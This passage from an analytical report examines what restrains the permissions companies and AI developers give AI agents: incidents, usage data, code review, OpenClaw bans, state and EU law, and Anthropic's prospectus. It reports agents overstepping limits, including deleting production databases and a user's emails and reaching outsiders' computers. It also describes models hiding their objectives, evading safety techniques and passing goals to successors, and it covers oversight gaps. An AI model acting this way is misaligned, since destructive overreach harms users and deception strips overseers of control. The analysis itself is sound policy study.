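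People also blame agents for damage they didn't do. In May 2026 a Railway customer, siriuswitje (2026), wrote in *AI agent replaced my data volume with empty one* that Railway's own agent had swapped the disk holding his website's data for an empty one. If he had posted the complaint on X that day, it would have made a convincing news story. About a week later, staff replied that the data was still there and that a company-wide outage had corrupted part of the database.

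The opposite error, in which an incident goes unreported, is probably more common. If a dental firm's agent nearly deleted the patient accounts, the firm could change a password and tell nobody, because the news would worry its customers and might lead its insurer to raise the premium. Companies that stopped using agents after an accident would also have little reason to announce it. Published cases therefore can't show how often agents do damage, and they probably overstate how often companies keep using agents afterwards.

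### Did publicity cause the fixes?

The Railway case is the best evidence that it did. On 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer deleted the wrong volume through the same API command. The customer, antjanlaban (2026), asked in *Postgress volume lost* whether Railway could recover the production data from any backup. An employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. The thread closed automatically, with no sign that the data was recovered or the API changed.

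After Crane's post, Railway recovered the data from its disaster backups and within days added a delay to the API. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) says the company made the change after seeing an AI agent delete a production database. The same command had caused two serious losses in two weeks, and Railway fixed it after Crane's loss, which millions of people had read about.

Other explanations are possible. The second accident may have persuaded engineers that the first was not a fluke. Railway may also have worried more about agents than about careless people, since Abdelwahab argues that agents act faster and don't stop for help after a mistake. The employee had already replied to the April customer in a duplicate thread, so Railway may have helped the customer there. Cooper told ABC News that the other improvements he was discussing with Crane were already under development.

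Some vendors add such controls without any public accident. Snowflake's *Restricted Session Scope for agents (General availability)* (2026) announced a limit on what an agent can do for a user, even if the user has wider rights, and mentioned no incident. Snowflake stores data for large companies, which may demand this kind of control before they buy. So publicity probably affected the timing of Railway's fix, and perhaps Replit's, but vendors might have made similar changes eventually.

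### Narrow fixes that leave room for more agents

The cases mostly fit the prediction. Replit removed one permission and left the agent free to work on test data. Railway kept the dangerous command but made its effect reversible. Amazon's fix fits less well because peer review covers production access in general, including changes that people make themselves. Even so, Amazon's rule is far from requiring approval for everything an agent does.

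Three cases are too few to show how common this response is. Even if one company in five gave up agents after an accident like these, there would be about an even chance that all three would keep using them. The cases are better evidence that narrow fixes are available and cheap. Keeping a deleted disk for two more days costs a hosting company very little, and a court could fault it for leaving out that kind of precaution. Since the PocketOS accident, a hosting company would also find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen an agent misusing a token that grants too much access.

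These fixes may eventually lead companies to give agents more autonomy. In the dental firm's break-even calculation, the approval step was worth keeping if more than one action in 100,000 was bad. If the firm could undo any deletion within two days, cutting the loss from $200,000 to $2,000, the break-even rate would rise to one in 1,000. The firm could then drop the approval step for an agent that made 100 times as many mistakes.

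## Surveys and usage data: how much autonomy companies grant

Most companies that use AI agents have never had an accident that reached the news. Surveys and usage records include many of these companies, so they give a better idea than news reports do of how much freedom agents normally get.

### What managers report

The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents from organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at about 22%. These are percentages of respondents, not companies, and several respondents may share an employer. McKinsey weighted the answers by each country's contribution to world GDP. It sells advice on adopting AI, so it benefits when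 companies believe their rivals are moving ahead with it.

The 40% measures how widely companies use agents, not what they allow the agents to do. The survey asked "to what extent" an organisation was using agents in each part of its business. It defined agents as systems that "act in the real world" and can plan and carry out several steps on their own. Scaling is the stage after experimenting and piloting. The dental firm would give the same answer whether its agent stopped for approval or held the production password.

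Large organisations have adopted agents faster than small ones. Fear of lawsuits alone should have the opposite effect, since by Shavell's argument a company with more assets has more to lose in court. Large organisations may be faster because agents save them more money, or because they have security staff to control what an agent can access.

Cost is the only reason for holding back that the survey measures directly. About a fifth of respondents said their organisation had limited its AI use because of operating costs, including the fees AI providers charge for the text a model reads or writes, and about a tenth said this of agents in particular. But these costs limit how much work agents do, not which actions they may take. A company with little money for AI could still let its one agent delete a database, and might even drop the approval step to save staff time.

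Poor results may also hold companies back, because a manager who can't see a gain from AI has little reason to extend an agent's permissions, however safe the agent is. Only 37% of respondents said AI had contributed anything to operating profit, about the same as a year earlier, although 80% said it had made them personally more productive.

McKinsey also asked which AI risks organisations were working to reduce. The list included inaccuracy, unauthorised or unintended actions, regulatory compliance and reputational damage. A company can work on any of these without cutting an agent's permissions, for example by training staff or buying monitoring software. The answers therefore don't show how many companies restrict agents because they fear a lawsuit.

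The most successful users seem to combine more agents with more controls. Tinkoff and colleagues compared 92 "high performers", who attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and described its value as significant, with other respondents. In most business functions, high performers were more than three times as likely to be scaling agents. They were also more likely to have decided when a person must check an AI's output, and to be working to prevent unauthorised actions. Controls may make wider use possible, or companies may add them after finding problems, but the group is too small and unusual to show which explanation is right.

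Surveys of programmers also measure how many use AI, not what they permit it to do, so a programmer who asks a chatbot one question each morning counts as a daily user. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 70% of developers use AI daily in 2026, and cites a 2025 report by Google, which sells coding tools, that put adoption at 90%.

### What experienced users stop approving

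Usage records come closer than surveys to measuring permissions. Anthropic's February 2026 study dates from when manual approval was still Claude Code's default. People with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work before Claude stops. Anthropic attributes the difference to beginners checking each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

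For ordinary programming, watching an agent and interrupting it when necessary seems an adequate substitute for approving each action. Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because it was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Someone who sees the agent editing the wrong file can stop it and lose only a few minutes. But watching is a poor substitute for approval when a single command can do all the damage. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and a user would have had to notice the command and react within that time.

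The comparison doesn't prove that experience makes users less cautious. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before Anthropic published the study had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that much may have been more willing to trust it from the start. Some of the newcomers' caution also came from the default setting, as Anthropic acknowledges. The records cover users, including some hobbyists, so they don't show what employers allowed.

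The length of the agent's longest turns is better evidence that trust grew. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It rose steadily instead of jumping when Anthropic released a better model, which suggests that something other than the agent's ability led people to leave it alone for longer. It fell somewhat from mid-January, as the number of users doubled. Most turns remained short, with a median of about 45 seconds.

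Users now gain experience quickly. In a later Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, average use of Claude Code was 20 hours a week. Auto mode is now the default, so users no longer have to decide to stop approving actions one by one.

### Which actions agents take alone

Anthropic also examined 998,481 actions by agents its customers had built on its models. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. 0.8% of the actions seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

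In a sample of that size, 0.8% is still about 8,000 actions. The small share isn't good evidence of caution, because it depends on the kind of work the agents do. A coding agent may edit files hundreds of times and never need to email anyone, even if it has permission to. The sample also counts actions, not companies, so it gives extra weight to agents that do long coding jobs.

Anthropic found that people were less involved in harder work. There was some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler (a program that translates code for a computer to run). Approving each step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them. Mistakes in complex work may also be harder to spot, so people could be reviewing the least on tasks where review would help the most.

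Anthropic had Claude rate groups of similar actions from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Automatic meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 and 4.4, and releasing bug fixes to live web applications scored 4.8 and 3.6. Few groups scored high on both. This fits the prediction that companies are most careful where an agent can hurt outsiders, but the evidence is weak because Claude inferred both scores from limited context and many of the riskiest actions may have been tests.

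### How review changed at one company

He and colleagues had more detailed records from a single employer. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, and merging adds it to the main version. A colleague normally reviews the change before it is merged. This review is an approval step, but it covers a finished piece of work rather than each command.

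The company paid for AI coding tools and set no limits on their use. It gave the researchers its records on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
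| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI. Nearly a third of all changes had no human review. About half had a human approval without any comment, and such approvals may be cursory.

Familiarity may have played a part, but much of this was due to workload. Pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, which doubled the load on each reviewer. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. If agents produce more than people can read, reviewers either hold up the work or stop reading it. A company can therefore lose much of the protection of an approval step without anyone deciding to remove it.

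He and colleagues report the review figures as a company-wide trend, which doesn't isolate AI as the cause. They used a stronger method for output, comparing each developer's work before and after starting to use AI and using colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed to account for general trends. Their main estimate is that AI, at April 2026 levels of use, raised a developer's output to 1.46 times its earlier level, less than the doubling in the raw figures. They think the effects are probably larger at a company this keen on AI than at an average one.

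Reducing human review did no obvious harm. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers weren't noticeably more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature soon after merging AI-written code. The company therefore had little reason to bring back fuller human review, and it may have been right not to.

But these measures would miss a rare disaster. Suppose one change in 100,000 could ruin the company. The 196,212 changes in the study would then include about two of these on average, too few to affect the overall rate of reversals. He and his colleagues also warn that their measures miss incidents and long-term maintenance problems.

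Employers can add to the pressure to approve quickly. Shopify made effective AI use a basic expectation of its staff, and Coinbase dismissed engineers who didn't adopt the tools, according to He and colleagues. Mann and Holmes report a similar policy at Meta in *Meta Officially Ties Employee Performance to AI Usage*. None of these policies requires anyone to skip a review, but an engineer whose employer counts merged changes has a personal reason to get them merged quickly, while the company bears most of the harm from a bad one.

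### Bans, approved tools and limited credentials

A company's security team can restrict agents before anyone considers legal liability, by deciding which agents employees may install and which accounts those agents can use. A ban gives up everything the company might have gained from the agent, so it makes most sense when the company can't enforce a narrower restriction.

OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger, was such a case in early 2026. It runs on a user's own computer, where it can read email, organise files and run commands. An employee who installs it on a work laptop may give it access to whatever they can open. It can also read messages from strangers and send data out, so it is open to attacks through hidden instructions. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Fortune (2026) that people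 could give it more authority than they realised.

In February, three South Korean technology companies, Naver, Kakao and Danggeun, told their staff not to use the agent at work. Kakao banned it from its internal network and work devices "to protect the company's information assets" (Seo, 2026, *AI Freely Controls Computers*). That reason concerns the company's own loss, although a leak of customer data could also lead to lawsuits.

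China's central government also warned state enterprises and agencies not to install OpenClaw on office computers. Officials advised other users to give it minimum permissions, limit its exposure to the internet, keep its logs on and avoid running it from an administrator account, which can change anything on a computer. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* notes that a Shenzhen district was meanwhile proposing subsidies of up to 2 million yuan, about $289,000, for OpenClaw applications. The two policies are compatible if officials object to how much OpenClaw can access and not to agents in general.

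The head of operations at Cisco, which makes networking equipment, began by inviting about 40 employees who had tried OpenClaw privately to describe their experiences openly, according to a March post by one of them on the company's blog (Cisco, 2026). A security team that knows why employees want a tool can look for a safer way to provide it, whereas a ban may lead employees to hide what they use.

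In *Nvidia, Startups Race to Make OpenClaw Safer to Use*, Palazzolo describes vendors preparing safer, "enterprise-ready" alternatives to OpenClaw after some embarrassing failures. In one, OpenClaw began deleting large numbers of emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta who works on AI alignment. If the alternatives let a security team set the limits, a company has less reason to keep a ban.

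Limited credentials are one way to do this. Kakao later let outside developers connect OpenClaw to services such as its calendar and maps. Digital Today reports that the connection uses a one-time token that expires after ten minutes. If an agent found an old token of this kind in an unrelated file, which is where the PocketOS agent found its token, it couldn't use it. Kakao's product shows that a company can reject an agent on its office laptops and still accept it where the company controls the access, though it doesn't show that Kakao lifted the ban on its own staff.

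Amazon is a clearer case of a company relaxing its rules. Late in 2025 it discouraged its engineers from using outside coding agents instead of its own tool, Kiro. TechRepublic's *Amazon Engineers Revolt Over AI Tool Restrictions* reports that security and compliance were central to Amazon's position because the company has to protect its code and its customers' data. About 1,500 employees supported a call on an internal forum for Amazon to adopt Claude Code. Critics inside the company wanted controls matched to particular risks instead of a broad restriction.

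By May 2026 Amazon had relented and allowed both Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Futurism's *Kiro Dreams of AI Sushi* attributes the change to growing demand from employees. The December outage involving Kiro evidently didn't stop Amazon from allowing more agents a few months later.

But security may not have been the main reason for the restriction. Orosz (2026), in *The Pulse*, connects it to Amazon's wish to improve Kiro, which would benefit if thousands of engineers had to use it. Companies have an incentive to describe commercial decisions as security measures, so their stated reasons are weak evidence of their motives.

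### Does the caution carry over into practice?

Companies seem stricter about which agents they let in than about what approved agents do afterwards. Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* (2026) describes companies letting agents send emails, move files and change live systems before they have settled the rules. An executive at Harness told Axios that most companies were "still figuring that part out". Harness sells software delivery tools, so it gains if customers feel unprepared, but the record of the 802 developers supports the same view. Their company kept human review but let it shrink as the volume grew.

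Approval steps seem to weaken with use, as people come to trust the agent and have too many requests to read carefully. Technical limits should last longer because they don't depend on anyone's attention. For example, credentials that don't let an agent delete live data will keep preventing deletion unless somebody replaces them. Companies that want lasting limits should therefore rely more on narrow credentials and reserve human approval for a few dangerous actions, so that people have time to read each request.

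### Why a survey can't identify the motive

Even from a survey that recorded every permission, it would be hard to tell whether liability affected what companies allowed. Suppose two firms require a person to approve their agents' actions, and each would drop this step if the gain exceeded the total expected cost. The annual figures are invented.

| | First firm | Second firm |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from dropping approval | $20,000 | $300,000 |
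| Expected losses of its own, including reputation | $35,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected legal bill | $5,000 | $400,000 |
| Decision now | keeps approval | keeps approval |
| Decision without any legal bill | keeps approval | drops approval |

The first firm would require approval even without liability, because its agent isn't useful enough to justify the other risks, but the second would drop the requirement. Both would say in a survey that they require approval, and both could truthfully tick "legal risk" as a concern. Researchers can't tell the two firms apart from a survey taken at a single date (a cross-section), because it doesn't show what either firm would do if its legal costs were different.

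Comparing industries doesn't show why companies limit agents' autonomy. Hospitals might give agents fewer permissions than software companies do because they fear lawsuits, or because agents are worse at hospital work. Asking managers for their main reason helps a little, but the Amazon case gives reason to doubt official explanations, and a manager may not know which factor decided the matter.

A better study would follow the same companies while the legal or insurance cost changed for only some of them. Insurance renewals could make this possible because companies renew in different months, so an insurer that adds an AI exclusion at renewal will affect some customers earlier than others. Researchers could compare each company's agent permissions before and after its renewal with those of companies still waiting to renew, much as He and colleagues compared developers who started using AI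 at different times.

If companies tightened their agents' permissions soon after an exclusion removed their insurance cover, and similar companies that were still insured did not, fear of having to pay for losses themselves would be a likely reason. The comparison would fail if insurers first added the exclusion for the customers whose agents worried them most, since those companies might have changed their permissions anyway. Researchers would also need both the insurance contracts and the permission settings, and these are usually held by different companies.

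## Laws, filings and disclosures: what restrains agents inside AI developers

Surveys of businesses reveal little about AI developers' own research, so outsiders have to rely on the law, on documents that developers file when they sell shares, and on what developers publish about themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on how much research their agents do. Each company chose what to count and did the counting, and each gains customers and investors if its models look capable.

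### How much research developers already delegate

In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This figure doesn't measure who decided what to write or how carefully anyone read the code. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) cite an earlier statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. The two figures probably count different things, since the share is unlikely to have fallen.

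Another Anthropic figure comes closer to measuring autonomy. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company says Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, based on work done in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings. Even if the true August share was half as large, it would still have grown at least thirteenfold in six months.

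People supervise the work that Claude leads, but the 26% could include very different forms of supervision. A researcher might approve each large experiment before it starts, as in the second setting at the dental firm, or might read a summary on Friday, which is much closer to the third.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

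Those interventions are weak evidence of caution, because people may have stepped in only when the agent got stuck. If so, human involvement will shrink as the agents improve, even if OpenAI doesn't relax any rules. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The newest indication comes from a 2 November amendment to Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing. In it, Anthropic says it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The definition is part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities, and meeting it would trigger extra safety rules. Anthropic based the statement on internal estimates and its expectations for future models, so it is partly a forecast.

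### Which restraints reach the research department

Accident law usually requires an injured outsider, but some campaigners are testing that limit. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) mentions a lawsuit in which a coalition of advocacy organisations accuses Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm. These are allegations, and American federal courts normally require an actual or imminent injury to hear a case. If a court decided that building such a model was enough, liability would apply directly to research.

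Insurers have little influence because developers carry most of their own risk. Reputation is also a weak restraint on them, since they can hide a failed experiment far more easily than an airline can hide a chatbot's bad advice.

Developers often give internal AI systems more freedom than the ones they sell, although security rules still apply to research. Kwon and Casper explain that companies often do research with "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request because they lack the usual training to refuse harmful ones. An internal agent may also be able to read the company's private code, change experimental code, start training runs and give work to other AI systems. A customer's agent would rarely have any of these permissions on the developer's computers. An employee with the right access can also rewrite the internal agent's instructions.

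A sensible reason for the difference is that a developer knows its employees and controls their computers, whereas a customer may be a stranger with bad intentions. But these safeguards protect the company against misuse by people and do little about an agent that pursues the wrong goal, which could do more damage with wider access.

### What California, New York and the EU require

A government can regulate research before an injury or a leak occurs. Kwon and Casper, of MIT's computer science laboratory, examined how far lawmakers had done this by January 2026. The main laws were California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the EU AI Act with its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models.

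| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use covered? | Yes, if "extensive" | Yes, if "extensive" and connected to New York | Probably, if the company puts a system into service for its own use |
| Regular reports | Confidential risk summary every quarter | Confidential risk summary every quarter | A safety framework; a detailed report when a model goes on the market |
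| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same circumstances | The code requires reports throughout a model's life |

The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The two state laws are almost identical on internal use. Both define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so developers must publish a transparency report only when they release a model. Under separate clauses, a large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risks from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must also review those assessments before it decides to use a model extensively inside the company.

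Neither state defines "extensively". A developer could run 200 copies of a model for a month, or even 200,000, and call it testing or an experiment. Kwon and Casper call this scope ambiguity, the first of three gaps they find in the laws.

The EU's wording is broader, but its limits are also uncertain. The Act exempts systems that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper argue that this shouldn't cover agents that speed up work on a commercial model, because the purpose of that work is a product. A developer's lawyers would probably disagree, and the point is untested. The argument concerns systems that a company puts into service in the EU, so a developer that runs its research agents only in California has a further defence. But if it sells the same model in Europe and has signed the code, it must assess serious risks over the model's whole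 life, including its development.

The second gap is that most of these checks happen at fixed times, while internal systems change continuously. Suppose a developer assesses a research agent in January and then gives it one new permission a week. By the end of March, the agent might be able to start training runs, rent computers and edit the code that monitors it. If the company judged each change to be minor, it wouldn't have to tell California anything until the next quarterly summary. The EU code fits agents better because it calls for an update when a model gains tools or computing power that materially change what it can do, though the developer still decides what counts as material.

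The third gap is that the regulator knows only what the developer reports about a model kept inside the company. When a company releases a model, customers complain about it, researchers test it and rivals study it, but an internal model produces none of this evidence. California and New York ask for summaries, not the test results behind them, and neither can independently check them. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where American inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data as it arrives.

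Their example of the problem is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in Congress in September 2025. It would let officials demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, but officials would first have to know that the developer had a system worth asking about. The bill's ban on unapproved deployment would apply only once a system left the developer's custody.

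This circularity matters less for Anthropic or OpenAI, which regulators already know, than for a smaller developer. New York has also addressed part of it by requiring large developers to register every two years. But a register of companies doesn't include their unreleased models, so officials could still be unaware that a registered company such as OpenAI had built something like Agent-4.

Whistleblowers could fill some of the gap. California protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to report concerns. An ordinary engineer who notices that a research agent has too much access may not be covered. New York's act has no equivalent protection.

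These laws require developers to assess and report risks, but none of them limits what a research agent may do or requires a person to approve its actions. Having to write down what the agents can do may make managers more careful. California's fines are small for a large developer, at up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, when its revenue was $16,956 million, according to Rijo.

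### The incentive to keep the best agents inside

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) explains why developers might use their best systems this way even if they disliked the risk. AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable workers at these companies. A developer that automates their work can build a better model sooner, and that model can then do more of the research, so the company that starts ahead gets further ahead. Stix and colleagues also expect some developers to sell less access to their strongest systems, because keeping them private gives the company an advantage over rivals.

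The second prediction has turned out only partly right so far. Developers need revenue from customers to pay for computing, and Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). On 9 November it released two versions of a new model, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, but gave access to Mythos only to organisations it had vetted for work such as cybersecurity and biomedical research. Developers do restrict some of their most capable systems and publicly cite safety as the reason, but outsiders could not easily tell such a restriction from one with a commercial motive.

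Stix and colleagues work mostly at Apollo Research, a group that studies "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developer didn't intend. They make five recommendations:

- Developers should test for scheming before they use a system internally, and apply controls if they find it.
- Written rules should decide which employees and AI systems can use the most advanced models, with several levels of access.
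- A board and a separate team should oversee internal use.
- Selected staff and government agencies should receive a description of each system before the company starts using it.
- Developers and governments should plan together for emergencies.

The written rules on access would affect permissions most directly, because they would require someone to justify each increase. The report to government would partly close the information gap that Kwon and Casper describe. But all five measures are advice to companies, and a developer racing its rivals has reasons to ignore it, as Stix and colleagues themselves explain. They suggest a bargain in which the developer shares information and the government helps it obtain electricity and better security.

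### Promises made in September 2026

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* of 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed a different kind of check, in which outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it, according to the news agency ANI. An evaluator present every week could notice when an agent gains a permission between quarterly reports. This would help only if evaluators can see the agents in training runs and research, as well as finished models, and can tell somebody outside the company what they find.

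Later that month Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is in principle broader than accident law, because these measures could apply to research that never harms an outsider.

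The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". It may be most likely to have an effect through investor lawsuits. A publicly traded company that claimed to follow the accord while knowing that its controls didn't exist could be sued for misleading investors, though it could avoid that risk by promising less.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Developers' statements about themselves are easier to trust when a false one could cost them money. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes the company's business to prospective investors. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue if the filing contains an important false statement or omits something they needed to know, and the company can't defend itself by showing that it was careful. Damages can't exceed what the public paid for the shares.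 CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that this was $81.3 billion when Anthropic listed on 19 November.

This threat makes some parts of the filing more reliable than others. A company is safer if it warns investors about every danger, since they can't easily complain later about one they had read about. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Anthropic's warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" is therefore poor evidence of how likely its managers think such outcomes are. Its claims about what already happens inside the company deserve more weight, because they could be proved false in court.

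Anthropic says its models write a large and growing share of its code and "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also says the models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by hiding their objectives, so it may become less able to measure whether they are aligned. These statements describe some of the conditions that *AI 2027* imagines, although neither suggests that current models have a plan of their own.

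Anthropic also warns that a misaligned model could undermine the research it works on, weaken the company's systems, or affect how later models train. CBS News reports that Anthropic considers flaws passed on to later models "difficult to detect or remediate". The company also accepts that AI could speed up research beyond the company's ability to evaluate and safeguard new models, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

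Anthropic expects that customers may sue it over harm to outsiders, even when they set up and supervised the agent themselves. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* lists injuries, damaged property and the release of hazardous substances among the possible harms. Anthropic adds that it is unsettled how legal rules based on human decisions apply to automated systems. Like the dental firm, then, Anthropic can't estimate s, the share of the harm it would have to pay for, even with highly paid lawyers. It also warns that the insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe.

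The filing also describes the risks to Anthropic of slowing down. The company's success depends largely on continuing to develop the most capable models, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, and the filing says extra safety testing could put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) concluded from the filing that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. By his account, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

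Mowshowitz also thinks the filing is one-sided and plays down the danger. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that it has little about the risks to everybody else. This is largely because the legal purpose of a prospectus is to protect people who buy shares, so it covers harm to outsiders mainly when Anthropic might have to pay for it. In the decision rule's terms, the document covers sH and leaves out the rest of H.

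A share sale can restrain research only to a limited extent, because a company that widens its agents' permissions satisfies the law by telling investors. The company would get into trouble for falsely claiming that people approve every training run, but it can avoid this by not making the claim.

On the day of the listing, Amodei pledged to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety requires, and not to bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic won't slow down unless the whole industry does. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic would delay one unsafe model but wouldn't give up its competitive position. Investors would find it hard to sue over the pledge, because courts tend to treat broad statements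 of good intentions as too vague to mislead anyone.

### Reasons for caution when nobody outside is hurt

Developers will probably be careful anyway, because leaked model weights or a spoiled training run could cost them so much. Since November, Anthropic has also had public shareholders, who can sell as soon as they hear of either.

Anthropic's stock market listing may be the most important restraint. The hypothetical developer in the theory section would keep its approval step only if an accident would cost it at least $10 billion. Anthropic was worth about $2 trillion on its first day of trading, so a half-percent fall in its share price would reach that threshold. American rules also require listed companies to disclose important cyber incidents promptly, which makes it harder to keep a theft of model weights secret.

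But shareholders would punish slowness too. If approval steps delayed Anthropic enough for OpenAI to release a clearly better model first, Anthropic's shares could easily fall by more than half a percent. The share price therefore gives managers a reason both to avoid an embarrassing accident and to keep up with rivals. Which reason is stronger depends on how likely they think they are to have an accident or fall behind. They see rivals' new models every few weeks, while an accident is something that might happen.

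Anthropic warns investors that a serious incident at any leading developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. This suggests another weakness in this restraint. If a careful company pays for its own precautions but may still suffer from a rival's mistake, it has less to gain from caution than it would if customers and politicians blamed only the company responsible.

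The cost of computing also gives AI developers reason both to restrict agents and to let them work without waiting for approval. Anthropic has signed about $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, Observer reports. It must pay about $252 billion to Google, Amazon and Microsoft "regardless of actual usage", according to figures that thezvi reproduces from The Wall Street Journal. An agent that wastes this computing time, or sits waiting for a person to approve its next experiment, wastes a great deal of money.

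If a quarter of the $70.7 billion goes on research, that is $17.7 billion a year. Approval steps that left those computers idle for an hour a day would waste about $740 million a year, while an unsupervised agent that spoiled a month of research would waste about $1.5 billion. On these rough assumptions, approval is worth its cost only if it prevents such an accident at least once every two years. If the developer gave the idle computers other work, approval would waste less and be worth keeping even if it prevented such accidents less often.

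Model weights are different because very few experiments require an agent to copy them out of the company. A developer gives up almost nothing by blocking this permission and could prevent a loss of many billions. A developer acting purely in its own interest should therefore guard its weights closely and let its agents run most experiments freely. Replit and Railway adopted similarly narrow limits after their accidents.

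Such limits would protect the company from theft and sabotage that it can recognise. They would protect it much less from a model that works as expected for months while passing its own goals on to its successor. As with Weil's punitive damages, there would be no early accident to make the company more careful, however much it had to lose.

People who care about more than the share price could still act on that risk. The law under which Anthropic is incorporated requires it to balance shareholders' interests against those of people its conduct affects. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board. Ordinary shareholders have much less influence, since the seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The founders'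 judgement therefore mostly determines how far Anthropic's research agents may go without approval.

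## The 2026 pauses: what AI developers did when their own agents reached outsiders

In 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing got into the computers of uninvolved organisations. Both companies then paused some of their research for days or weeks. This sequence comes close to a natural experiment, an unplanned event that lets us compare what people did before and after it. If liability and bad publicity are what restrain developers, we would expect them to stop work when an agent reaches an outsider but carry on after a failure that only they know about.

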